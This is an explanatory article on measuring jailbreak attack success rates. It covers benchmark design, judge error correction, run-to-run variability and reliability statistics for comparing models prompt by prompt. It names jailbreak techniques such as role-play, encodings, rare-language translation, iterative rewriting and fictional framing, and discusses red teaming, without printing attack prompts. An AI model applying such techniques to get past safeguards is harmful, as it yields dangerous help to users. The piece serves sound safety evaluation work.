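# Equal attack success rates and disagreement between models on individual prompts

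## What an attack success rate counts and what it leaves out

Developers train most public large language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with building a weapon or running a fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give the harmful answer anyway. The attack success rate, the usual measure of how well a model resists jailbreaks, is the share of prompts in a test set for which the model gives the harmful answer. Researchers use it to rank models, buyers consult it before choosing one, and developers use it to check whether a fix has worked.

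Two models can have the same attack success rate and still fail on different prompts. The rates alone can't show whether they do, because of how testers calculate them.

### The parts of a jailbreak benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed test given to many models under the same conditions. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes one from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI tests. It uses 264 plainly worded harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven categories ranging from violent crime and indiscriminate weapons to defamation and breaches of privacy. The testers first send each request unchanged, as a baseline, and then send it again wrapped in attacks, such as a role-play or an encoding that disguises the wording. Each prompt is a separate conversation with a single response. Across the eight models, the share of harmful answers rose from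 11.08% on the plain requests to 18.65% on the attacked ones.

In testing terms, an item is the full prompt, meaning the request together with the attack. The same request inside two different attacks makes two items, and a model may well fail on only one of them.

A judge, which can be a person, a rule or another language model, decides which responses are harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the judge as a function that takes a request and the model's response, and returns 1 if the attack succeeded, meaning the model failed, and 0 otherwise.

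Assigning that 1 or 0 is harder than it sounds. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) traces how the methods have changed. Early studies looked for a stock refusal phrase and counted the attack as a success if they found none. This takes little compute, but it can count an irrelevant answer as a harmful one. Later studies trained classifiers to recognise harmful behaviour, asked a general-purpose language model to judge the response, or gave it a rubric with separate questions on whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is. The MLCommons judge gives a response 0 to 2 points for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and 0 to 2 for how much usable help it contains. In most categories, a response fails if it scores 2 on either scale.

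The attack success rate depends on how failure is defined. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that an attack that translates requests into less common languages had a success rate of 96.0% when they searched the answers for refusal phrases and 2.7% when they used a rubric. Many of the answers they read from one of the models only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

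### From a table of results to one number

The judge's verdicts form a table with one row for each model and one column for each item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, uses the standard name for this table, the response matrix. Each cell records how one model did on one item. For jailbreak tests, the natural entries are 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe response, so a model's attack success rate is the average of its row.

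Take two models, A and B, and a set of 200 prompts. Each model answers every prompt once. Each fails on 60 of them, so both have an attack success rate of 30%. With the columns sorted into groups, their response matrix looks like this:

| | 24 prompts | 36 prompts | 36 prompts | 104 prompts | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60/200 = 30% |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60/200 = 30% |

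Both models fail on 24 of the 200 prompts and neither fails on 104. Only one model fails on each of the remaining 72, so their disagreement rate is 72/200, or 36%. Their attack success rates are equal because A alone fails on 36 of those 72 prompts and B alone on the other 36. When the rates are equal, these two counts must also be equal, however large they are.

An attack success rate doesn't show which prompts a model failed on. Model A failed on 60 of 200 prompts, and more than 10^51 different sets of 60 prompts would give the same 30% rate. The rate also gives every prompt the same weight. If the failures unique to A were all answers about weapons and those unique to B were all passages of copyrighted text, both models would still have a rate of 30%.

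*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that every benchmark run produces a result for each item, but researchers routinely discard these results once they have computed the totals. Existing archives show that the results can be kept. The paper presents OpenEval, which holds more than 10.7 million item-level responses, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* lists 92.1 million across 270 benchmarks. For jailbreak tests, though, there are good reasons to withhold item-level results. MLCommons publishes an overall grade for each model and the change in its safety under attack, but not the attacked prompts or each model's results by category of harm. Maple and colleagues explain that developers could train against prompts they had seen, and that the judge is not yet accurate enough to support finer results with reliable margins of error.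 As a result, outsiders without special access cannot compare any two of the eight models prompt by prompt.

### How far two models with equal rates can disagree

Someone who has only the two rates can still work out limits on the disagreement. Let both rates equal *p*, and let *c* be the share of prompts on which both models fail. A then fails alone on a share *p* − *c*, and so does B. The disagreement rate is the sum of the two:

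*d* = 2(*p* − *c*)

In the example *p* is 0.30 and *c* is 24/200 = 0.12, which gives *d* = 0.36 as before.

Everything now depends on *c*, which the rates do not fix. The overlap is largest when both models fail on exactly the same prompts. Then *c* = *p* and the disagreement rate is 0. Two constraints stop the overlap from shrinking for ever. It cannot fall below zero, so *d* can be at most 2*p*. And the share of prompts on which neither model fails, which is 1 − 2*p* + *c*, cannot fall below zero either. This keeps *c* at or above 2*p* − 1, and so *d* can be at most 2(1 − *p*). Whichever limit is tighter applies:

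0 ≤ *d* ≤ 2 × min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

The disagreement rate between A and B could therefore have been anywhere from 0 to 60%. At 60%, the two models would have no failures in common and would fail on 120 different prompts between them. Agreement statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which correct for the agreement expected by chance, help to place a result within this range.

Two models with the same attack success rate can disagree most when that rate is 50%, because each could be safe on every prompt where the other fails. At a shared rate of 2%, they can disagree on at most 4% of prompts, but that low limit is no evidence that they share weak points. On a set of 200 prompts, each model would fail on four, and those could be eight different prompts.

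When two models' attack success rates differ, the difference is the minimum share of prompts on which they disagree. A model with a 30% success rate and a model with a 40% rate must disagree on at least 10% of prompts, and could disagree on as many as 70%.

Models that score about the same overall can still disagree on many individual prompts. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports 41 pairs of models that a short test could not tell apart by overall level on any of eight safety benchmarks. These pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 out of roughly 5,000 prompts.

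### Why two models differ on a prompt

Part of a count like that is noise. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated the same questions on the same hosted models, the typical model received a different verdict on 2.8% of items under one benchmark's judge and on 25% under another's. A cell in which A has a 1 and B has a 0 can result from chance, a mistake by the judge, or a lasting difference between the models.

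A language model usually draws each next word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another. Most benchmarks try each prompt only once, and Larsen (2025) objects in *The Instability of Safety* that this amounts to assuming the answer never changes. It is more accurate to give each model a per-prompt failure probability, which is the chance that it fails on a given prompt in one fresh attempt. A model's failure profile is the list of these probabilities for all the prompts in a set.

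Chance alone could produce the 36% disagreement between A and B in the table above. Suppose A and B are two runs of a single model that fails 40% of the time on each of 150 prompts and never fails on the other 50. Each run should fail on about 150 × 0.4 = 60 prompts. Both runs should fail on about 150 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 24, and each should fail alone on about 150 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 36, which leaves 104 with no failure. These counts match the table, so with one response per prompt, the disagreement doesn't show that A and B are different models. The same counts would also fit two models whose answers never vary between runs and which differ on the same 72 prompts every time.

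The judge adds errors of its own. On one set of responses with human labels, the best of the six judges that Mu compared agreed with people 92.3% of the time. Suppose its mistakes fall at random, equally often on harmful and harmless responses. Two models that behaved identically on every prompt would then still appear to disagree on 2 × 0.077 × 0.923, or about 14% of them: 28 prompts in a set of 200. Many judges do worse. The MLCommons judge passed 16.4% of harmful responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe responses as harmful. (The second figure cannot hold for the benchmark as a whole, since a judge that flagged 37.9% of all safe answers could not have returned an overall rate of 18.65%. It must describe a harder mix of responses.)

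Judge errors can also be systematic. Chouldechova and colleagues relay a case in which two judges often misread one Claude model's particular way of answering safely as harmful, a mistake they seldom made with other models. This kind of error recurs every time the model answers, so asking again does not remove it. A judge can also misread two similar responses in the same way, in which case its mistake is counted as agreement.

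A lasting difference means that A and B have different failure probabilities on the same prompt, so their disagreement can't be explained by sampling chance or judge error alone. If A fails nine times in ten and B once in ten, collecting more responses will make the contrast clearer, and a careful human reader will confirm it. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) showed that such differences exist even between models that share their training data and safety training. They collected 20 responses per prompt and checked a sample of the judge's labels against human ones. In most real comparisons, all three causes probably contribute, but a single run can't show how much each one does.

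### What hangs on the cause

If the disagreements on the 72 disputed prompts are due to chance, they give a buyer no reason to prefer A or B, and the buyer may as well choose on price or speed. If the differences last, the buyer should look at the subjects of the prompts. A counselling service has good grounds to reject a model that gives dangerous answers about self-harm, even if the other model fails just as often on requests for song lyrics. It would be wise to have someone read the 144 responses to the disputed prompts before rejecting either model, because some of the apparent failures may be the judge's mistakes.

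For a developer who wants to patch a model, chance is the more misleading cause. The obvious method is to collect the failed prompts and train the model to refuse them. In the one-model version of the example, a single run puts 60 prompts on the list and leaves off 90 others that had the same 40% probability of failing. If judge errors caused the disagreement, some of the listed responses were harmless, and the patch trains the model to refuse prompts it had handled well. If the models differ consistently, a list made for A is of limited use for B, because it contains only 24 of B's 60 failures.

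An auditor faces the same problem when a developer replaces a certified model with a new version and reports that the attack success rate is still 30%. If the two versions consistently fail on different prompts, the new one may fail on 36 prompts that the old one answered safely, and the old test results don't show which ones. If they differ only by chance, the new version is no worse than the original, but the original certificate is worth reviewing, because on 90 of the 140 prompts the auditor saw answered safely, the model would give the harmful answer two times in five.

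## Checking that two attack success rates can be compared

If the old and new versions both score 30%, an auditor can compare the two figures only if they measure the same thing and measure it equally well. The developer may have given each prompt one attempt on the old model and five on the new one, or the judge may misread one version's answers more often than the other's. Chouldechova and colleagues set out the conditions under which two attack success rates can support a claim about relative safety.

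### The quantity behind a rate

They start with a medical trial. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These figures are certain for the patients in the trial, but doctors want to know about future patients, so they treat each percentage as an estimate of survival in a wider population. To call the new treatment better, they must also decide that three-year survival is the right measure, given the side effects and the cost. And if the researchers had followed one group for two years and the other for three, the comparison would be worthless no matter how many patients they enrolled.

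An attack success rate is also an estimate. The true rate, *a*, depends on the success criteria, which define what counts as a harmful response; the distribution of harmful goals, meaning the whole population of requests the tester cares about; and the attack conditions, which cover what the attacker knows, what they can change and what resources they have. Testers rarely have an expert to apply the criteria to every response, and they never have the whole population of requests. They use a judge and a finite list of prompts instead, so the measured rate can differ from the true rate.

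Comparing two rates requires conceptual coherence, which means that the two true rates measure the same thing, and measurement validity, which means that each measured rate is a good estimate of its own true rate. Comparing a rate based on one attempt with a rate based on fifty fails the first requirement, even with a perfect judge. A judge that misclassifies one model's responses violates the second, even if both models are tested with the same protocol. A confidence interval doesn't help with either problem, because it usually covers only sampling error.

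The success criteria also have to be worth measuring. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts a response as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus". The definition is precise, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety.

### Same prompts, same attempts, same settings

If two models faced different prompts, a difference in their attack success rates may only reflect how hard the prompts were. Chouldechova and colleagues make this point about comparing one model's rates across categories of harm, since the prompts on adult content might be a much easier test than the prompts on hate speech.

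Two models' attack success rates may not be comparable even when the prompts are identical, because a developer may have trained one model on those prompts or an attacker may have tuned them against the other. The MLCommons benchmark had a problem similar to the second. Its testers used Qwen 2.5 7B to help write the prompts for one attack and to choose the strongest version of each attack, then tested the same model. Maple and colleagues noticed the overlap only after the run, and they warn that the benchmark may overstate how much safety this model loses under attack.

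The number of attempts matters more than the name "attack success rate" suggests. Many studies don't count the share of attacks that succeed. They try each request several times and count it as a success if any attempt works. If a model fails with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* at 1%, one attempt gives a 1% chance of a failure and 392 attempts give a 98% chance. The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined. The researchers had sampled 392 responses per request for their own attack and a single response for a rival attack, and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. Nobody can tell from those numbers which attack is better. (When Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no attack at all,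 83% of them succeeded at least once.)

Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks on the model Vicuna-7B reversed when they limited each attack to five responses per request. The success rate of an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request fell from 64% of requests to 16%, while the rate of one that hides the request in a science-fiction story rose from 32% to 66%. They had also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole change.

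The same problem affects comparisons between models. Suppose one model has a rate of 30% with one attempt per prompt and another has a rate of 30% with five. If every prompt carries the same risk and the attempts are independent, the second model fails on only about 7% of individual attempts. Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would, with 50 attempts per request, count about 39.5% of requests as successful attacks even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

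Settings are easier to overlook. They include the system prompt (the standing instruction a model receives before the user's message), the limit on response length, and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Nguyen and colleagues ran two of their three models at a temperature of 0.8 and the third at 0.6. Vicuna had the highest overall attack success rate under all three judges, but the researchers decline to say why, because the models differed in design, training and settings.

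Two models' settings can be comparable without being identical. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a test for toxic speech in Canada would need separate procedures for English and French, but a single definition of toxic speech. By the same reasoning, a buyer who plans to run each model on its developer's default settings can sensibly test them that way. The test would then compare the two products as sold, so the buyer couldn't attribute a difference to safety training alone.

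Checking any of this requires a record of what the testers did. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their attack success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. Readers usually can't correct for a mismatch unless the testers logged their results in great detail.

### Prompts whose answers would break the policy

A prompt belongs in the test only if answering it would be a failure. In 2024, Chu and colleagues published 160 prompts, ten for each of sixteen categories drawn from the usage policies of large AI companies. Even without any attack, 31% to 52% of the prompts succeeded, depending on the model, and in some categories the rate reached 80% to 94%. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the prompts were not harmful. One prompt in the adult content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

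Chouldechova and colleagues audited the ten prompts on "political activities" against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. The policy forbade users to "perform or facilitate" political campaigning, including producing campaign materials for particular demographic groups. The auditors found that answering one prompt would clearly break the policy, answering two would clearly be acceptable, and the other seven were borderline.

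Most of the prompts ask whether the model *can* do something and give no details of any campaign, so a model that says yes has not campaigned for anyone. One prompt asks for campaign materials for various demographic groups but never mentions politics, and Llama 3 answered it as a marketing request. On both acceptable prompts, Llama 3 asked for more information and wrote no campaign material. The only clearly violating prompt asked for advice on targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused it.

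Several of the borderline cases depend on how the word "facilitate" is interpreted, so a stricter reader could count more of them as violations. Even so, the audit weakens the conclusion Chu and colleagues drew from this category. They reported a success rate above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented it as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy.

Bad prompts can also make two models look equally unsafe when they are not. Models A and B each failed on 60 of 200 prompts, but suppose that the 36 prompts on which only B failed were all harmless questions, which B had no reason to refuse. On the remaining 164 prompts, A fails on 60, or 37%, and B fails on 24, or 15%.

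### Judge accuracy, model by model

Even with good prompts and matched conditions, the judge can distort a comparison by missing harmful responses or flagging safe ones. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it flags.

Suppose that a model gives harmful responses at a true rate of *a*. The judge catches a share TPR of these, which adds TPR × *a* to the measured rate. The other responses, a share 1 − *a* of the total, are safe, and the judge's false alarms add FPR × (1 − *a*). So

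expected measured rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on two models, subtracting one model's equation from the other's gives

measured difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference

A shared error of this kind shrinks the gap between two models. As long as the TPR is above the FPR, it cannot create or reverse a gap, apart from sampling noise, so equal measured rates would suggest equal true rates. This inference can fail when the judge's error rates differ between the models, as in the two cases in the table. Models C and D are an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, with the error rates that their figures imply. Models E and F show the opposite problem.

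| Model | True rate | TPR | FPR | Judge accuracy | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.46 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.60 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 83% | 0.41 |
| F | 0.40 | 0.875 | 0.10 | 89% | 0.41 |

C and D are equally unsafe, but D's measured attack success rate is 14 percentage points higher because the judge misses more of C's harmful responses and flags more of D's safe ones as harmful. A tester who checked only the judge's overall accuracy would not notice the problem, because the accuracy is 80% for both models.

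Models E and F have the same measured attack success rate, but F gives harmful responses a third more often. On 200 prompts, E gives 60 harmful responses. The judge correctly flags 54 of them and wrongly flags 28 of the 140 safe ones, for a total of 82. F gives 80 harmful responses. The judge correctly flags 70 of them and wrongly flags 12 of the 120 safe ones, also for a total of 82.

Even on a single set of responses, a judge can have high overall accuracy and still be wrong about many of the responses it calls harmful. Mu tested one judge on 330 responses that were not outright refusals, 73 of which were actually harmful. The judge labeled 85.5% of the responses correctly, but more than a third of those it called harmful were not.

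There is fairly good evidence that judges treat models differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge built on ChatGPT put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, so which model looked safer depended on the judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests this more directly, using human labels for 6,642 responses from four models. On harmful requests sent without any attack, a widely used judge from the HarmBench benchmark correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Guessing would have scored 50%, since half the responses in each group were harmful. The judge would score higher on an ordinary benchmark, because the labellers saw only responses that another judge had already flagged, which removed most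 of the easy refusals. That filter may also have left harder cases for one model than for the other. Still, the 13-point gap is reason enough to check a judge on each model separately.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can run the formula backwards. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

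*a* = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For E this gives (0.41 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.30, and for F it gives (0.41 − 0.10) / 0.775 = 0.40, which are the true rates. The error rates come from a calibration set, a sample of responses that both people and the judge have labelled.

The calibration set has to resemble the responses in the test. The formula gives an impossible true rate of −42% with the MLCommons judge's error rates, which must come from a harder mix of responses than the benchmark as a whole.

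Good calibration also requires many labels. Suppose people label 100 harmful and 100 safe responses from each of E and F, or 400 in all. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected difference of 10 points would have a 95% margin of error of about ±10 points, even with unlimited test prompts.

When the measured rates are equal, each model needs its own calibration set, even though sharing one would halve the work. Correcting equal rates with the same error rates always gives equal results, either 0.30 for both models with E's error rates or 0.40 for both with F's.

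When the measured rates differ, a shared correction can rank the wrong model higher. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models judge answers to exam questions from two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. He measured a judge's quality as TPR − FPR, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For one judge, Mistral Large, this was 0.09 on Gemma's biology answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The values for mathematics were much closer, at 0.40 and 0.52. In one of the two subjects, a shared correction ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. Judging exam answers differs from judging harmful ones, so jailbreak tests may not show gaps this large, but the risk of a reversal remains because it follows from the formula. Fiedler advises testers to measure the judge's quality on each model, with a margin of error, before they share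 a calibration set.

### Swapping the judge

Testers who can't collect that many human labels can still measure how much their results depend on the judge. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured this with Garak, an open-source scanner that sends a model many kinds of attack and reports a success rate for each. They ran 25 categories of attack against Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, with the temperature at 0 to keep the responses as stable as possible. Three runs per model produced about 23,000 pairs of prompt and response. Garak's own judges, most of which look for fixed words or patterns, scored every response, and then the language model Grok-4.1 scored them again.

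For each category, Erez and colleagues measured the disagreement rate between the two judges, which is the share of responses on which they gave different verdicts. The judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. The rate was 97% in a category where the attacks try to get the model to support false claims, and 1.3% in one where the model has to complete an offensive phrase.

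To find out which judge was right, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the responses in the 22 unstable categories. Garak's judges matched its labels 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 matched them 89%, though Garak's judges matched more often in four categories. The choice of judge could raise or lower a category's attack success rate by as much as 33 percentage points.

The disagreement counts are more reliable than the accuracy figures. GPT-5.2, much like Grok-4.1, is a language model applying a general rubric, so the two may make the same kinds of mistakes. GPT-5.2 agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 sampled responses, but the paper's first author assigned all of those labels alone. Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of success rather than from mistakes by either judge.

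Erez and colleagues report that the uncertainty was much the same for all three target models. However, they based it on a single figure for the judge's accuracy in each category, and they seem to have pooled the three models to calculate that figure. If so, the uncertainty would come out the same for every model even if the judge's accuracy differed between them.

The method is cheap to copy, since rescoring a full scan with Grok-4.1 cost $5.25. A tester with two models can save all their responses, score them with two different judges, and see whether the models' rates are equal under both. If the rates differ under either judge, human reviewers should label a sample of each model's responses before anyone calls the models equal. Equal rates under both judges make the result more credible but not certain, because judges can share mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes harmful requests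 on which several judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

### Red teaming without rates

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to red teaming that produces rates for comparison, but much red teaming only looks for examples of failure. A tester who wants to know whether a model can ever be made to give instructions for a weapon needs only one response that an expert confirms, and can use any prompt, change the settings and try a thousand times to get it. Succeeding on both A and B shows that both can fail, but doesn't measure how often they do.

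## Measuring how consistently a model fails on each prompt

Suppose models A and B pass all of these checks and still have the same attack success rate of 30%. Before comparing them prompt by prompt, a tester should run A a second time on the same prompts. If A's two runs disagree about as often as A and B do, the disagreement between A and B is not evidence that the models differ.

### Comparing a model with itself

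Let *p* be a model's failure probability on one prompt. Two attempts on that prompt give different results if the first fails and the second is safe, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *p*), or if the first is safe and the second fails, which has the same probability. The chance that the two attempts disagree is therefore

2*p*(1 − *p*)

If a model answers the same prompt twice, the chance that the attack works only once is zero for a prompt that always or never works, 18% for one that works one time in ten, and 50% for one that works half the time. A tester can't tell from a single response how often a prompt works.

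If model G fails with probability 0.3 on every prompt, and model H always fails on 30% of prompts and never on the others, both have an attack success rate of 30%. Two runs of G will disagree on about 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of prompts, while two runs of H will never disagree.

Cohen's kappa puts these figures on a scale that corrects for chance agreement. For two runs of one model, the expected kappa depends only on *m* and *v*, the mean and variance of *p* across all prompts.

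The expected share of prompts on which the runs disagree is the average of 2*p*(1 − *p*), or twice the average of *p* minus twice the average of *p*². The average of *p*² is *m*² + *v*, from the definition of variance. So

expected self-disagreement = 2*m*(1 − *m*) − 2*v*

Two unconnected runs with a failure rate of *m* would disagree on 2*m*(1 − *m*) of prompts. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of actual to chance disagreement, which, for a large set of prompts, gives

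expected self-kappa = *v* / [*m*(1 − *m*)]

Model G has the same failure probability on every prompt, so *v* is 0 and its kappa with itself is 0. For H, *v* is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the largest value possible at a 30% failure rate, and its kappa with itself is 1. The model in the earlier example, which fails 40% of the time on 150 prompts and never on the other 50, has a *v* of 0.03 and a kappa of 0.14.

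A self-kappa of 0 can be a valid result. No prompt is riskier for G than any other, so its failures have no pattern for another model to share.

### How often refusals flip

Larsen measured how often four small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) change their answers from one attempt to the next. Each model responded to 876 plainly worded harmful requests 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model.

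Two runs would disagree less often than that, because 20 attempts give the result more chances to change. A prompt that works one time in ten gives mixed results in 18% of pairs of attempts, but in 88% of sets of 20. Using three labels also inflates the figure, since a change from a refusal to a partial answer counts as a flip. When Larsen merged partial answers with refusals, the average share of prompts that flipped fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. When they were merged with compliance instead, it fell to 17.8%.

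The instability was concentrated in a few subjects. For 89% of the 112 requests involving copyrighted material, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses received the same label. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm were that unstable.

With five seeds at a temperature of 0, labels flipped on 5% to 12% of prompts, compared with 13% to 24% at a temperature of 1.0. A model at temperature 0 should always choose the most likely next word, but tiny differences in how graphics chips round numbers can change the choice. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that outputs also varied at temperature 0 in hosted models, which users reach over the internet. They sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated itself exactly 98.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 58.5%, though a change in wording doesn't necessarily change the label.

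Larsen also found that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the most common label among all 20 responses 92.5% of the time, and therefore recommends at least three responses per prompt, and more at higher temperatures. But the most common label is the wrong measure for studying attack success rates. If a model fails on a prompt 8 times in 20, the most common label may well be "refusal", yet the prompt still adds 0.4 expected failures to every run.

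The best figures for hosted models come from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who found typical self-disagreement rates of 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer and 25% on TruthfulQA. Do-Not-Answer is a set of harmful requests, and a trained classifier scores the responses. TruthfulQA tests whether answers are true, and its judge measures how similar they are to reference answers, so a small change in wording can push an answer across the judge's cut-off. The two benchmarks also contain different questions, so the difference in judges may not explain the whole gap.

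Two models in that study show why self-disagreement matters in a comparison. They had different names in the provider's catalogue and disagreed with each other on 8.0% to 9.4% of items. But each disagreed with itself on 10.0% to 10.2%, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues concluded that both names probably referred to the same model.

The repeat run should follow soon after the first. Another hosted model's results on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items differed from its results two months earlier. Resampling alone would have changed about 2.0%, so the provider had probably changed something about the model without renaming it.

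### How much of the flipping comes from the judge

A language model used as a judge can give different verdicts on the same response. A failure probability measured with such a judge therefore reflects both the tested model's randomness and the judge's.

To measure how consistently jailbreaks work, Monteuuis and colleagues counted one as successful only if the judge returned a harmful verdict every time in a series of up to ten. They ran four attacks against five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and used two sizes of Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, as judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they tested.

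All of the drop came from the judge, not from unreliable jailbreaks. With the judge's temperature at 0, the rate for ten verdicts equalled the rate for one in every combination. With the judge's temperature at 1.0, the ten-verdict rate for an attack that escalates its requests over a conversation was 32% instead of 86%. The absence of a drop at temperature 0 also suggests that the judge was scoring the same responses each time, because new responses from the target models would normally have varied.

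The size of these effects is uncertain. Monteuuis and colleagues mention a test set of ten prompts, on which a single changed result moves a rate by 10 points, but in their appendix they calculate margins of error for 1,000 prompts with five seeds each. At a rate of 80%, that gives a margin of about ±1 point, while ten prompts with five seeds would give at least ±11. The result at temperature 0 doesn't depend on the number of prompts, since a judge with no randomness must give the same verdict each time it sees the same response.

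Larsen isolated the judge's effect in a different way, by looking at prompts on which a model produced exactly the same text with all five seeds at temperature 0, so any change in label had to come from the judge. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku at its default temperature, gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and on 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B. It was therefore less consistent on Qwen's responses than on Llama's, and a tester who ignored this would overstate how inconsistent Qwen is.

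The simplest remedy is to run the judge at temperature 0, or to score every saved response twice and see how often the verdict changes. However, temperature 0 can hide the judge's errors. If a judge misreads borderline responses half the time, scoring them twice will reveal the inconsistency. A judge with no randomness will misread a given response either every time or never, and a repeated mistake looks like a consistent property of the model being tested.

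### Reliability and the noise correction

A tester must estimate two failure profiles before comparing them. For each prompt, the tester collects *k* responses and uses the share that fail as the estimate. The reliability of the profile is the correlation, across prompts, between these estimates and a second set collected in the same way.

With one response per prompt, the reliability equals the expected self-kappa. The covariance between two runs across prompts is *v*, because only the differences in *p* carry over from one run to the next. Each run has variance *m*(1 − *m*), so the correlation between runs is *v* / [*m*(1 − *m*)].

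More responses raise the reliability because averaging *k* of them divides the variance due to chance by *k* and leaves *v* alone. If *ρ*₁ is the reliability with one response, the reliability with *k* responses is

*ρ*ₖ = *kρ*₁ / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*₁]

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which comes from research on human mental tests. It lets a tester measure reliability without collecting a second full set of responses. The tester numbers the responses to each prompt, calculates one failure profile from the odd-numbered responses and one from the even-numbered ones, and correlates the two. If that correlation is *r*, it is the reliability of a profile based on *k*/2 responses, and doubling the number gives

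*ρ*ₖ = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

Comparing the odd-numbered responses with the even-numbered ones is safer than comparing the first half with the second, because a hosted model may change during the test.

Noise makes two profiles look less alike than they are. Spearman's correction, published in 1904, removes this effect by dividing the observed correlation between models A and B by the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

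corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(*ρ*_A × *ρ*_B)

Suppose that a single response per prompt gives A a reliability of 0.2 and B a reliability of 0.8. With attack success rates of 30%, two runs of A would disagree on about 34% of prompts and two runs of B on about 8%. Suppose also that the true correlation between their failure profiles is 0.8. The tester would expect to see the following:

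| Responses per prompt | Reliability of A | Reliability of B | Observed correlation between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.73 |

With one response per prompt, the models seem to have little in common, but dividing the observed correlation of 0.32 by √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4 recovers the true correlation of 0.8. The other rows also give 0.8. Chang and colleagues applied this correction to their data, which had 20 responses per prompt. In one batch of twelve models, the reliabilities were between 0.935 and 0.953. By the Spearman–Brown formula, they would have been only about 0.42 to 0.50 with a single response per prompt.

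Even with the correction, a study needs enough data. Dividing by 0.4 multiplies any sampling error in the observed correlation by 2.5, and errors in the reliabilities add to that. A corrected correlation can even exceed 1. The correction also doesn't remove a judge's repeated mistakes, because they appear in both halves of the data and raise the reliability.

To reach a reliability of 0.9, a tester needs 36 responses per prompt for model A in the example and three for model B. A pilot with two responses per prompt is enough to estimate which case applies to a model. If the two responses disagree on a share *D* of prompts, the single-response reliability is about 1 − *D* / [2*m*(1 − *m*)].

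The estimate for a single prompt can be imprecise even when the profile as a whole has good reliability. If a prompt causes a failure 30% of the time, its estimate from 20 responses has a standard error of 10 percentage points. If all 20 responses are safe, the failure probability could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

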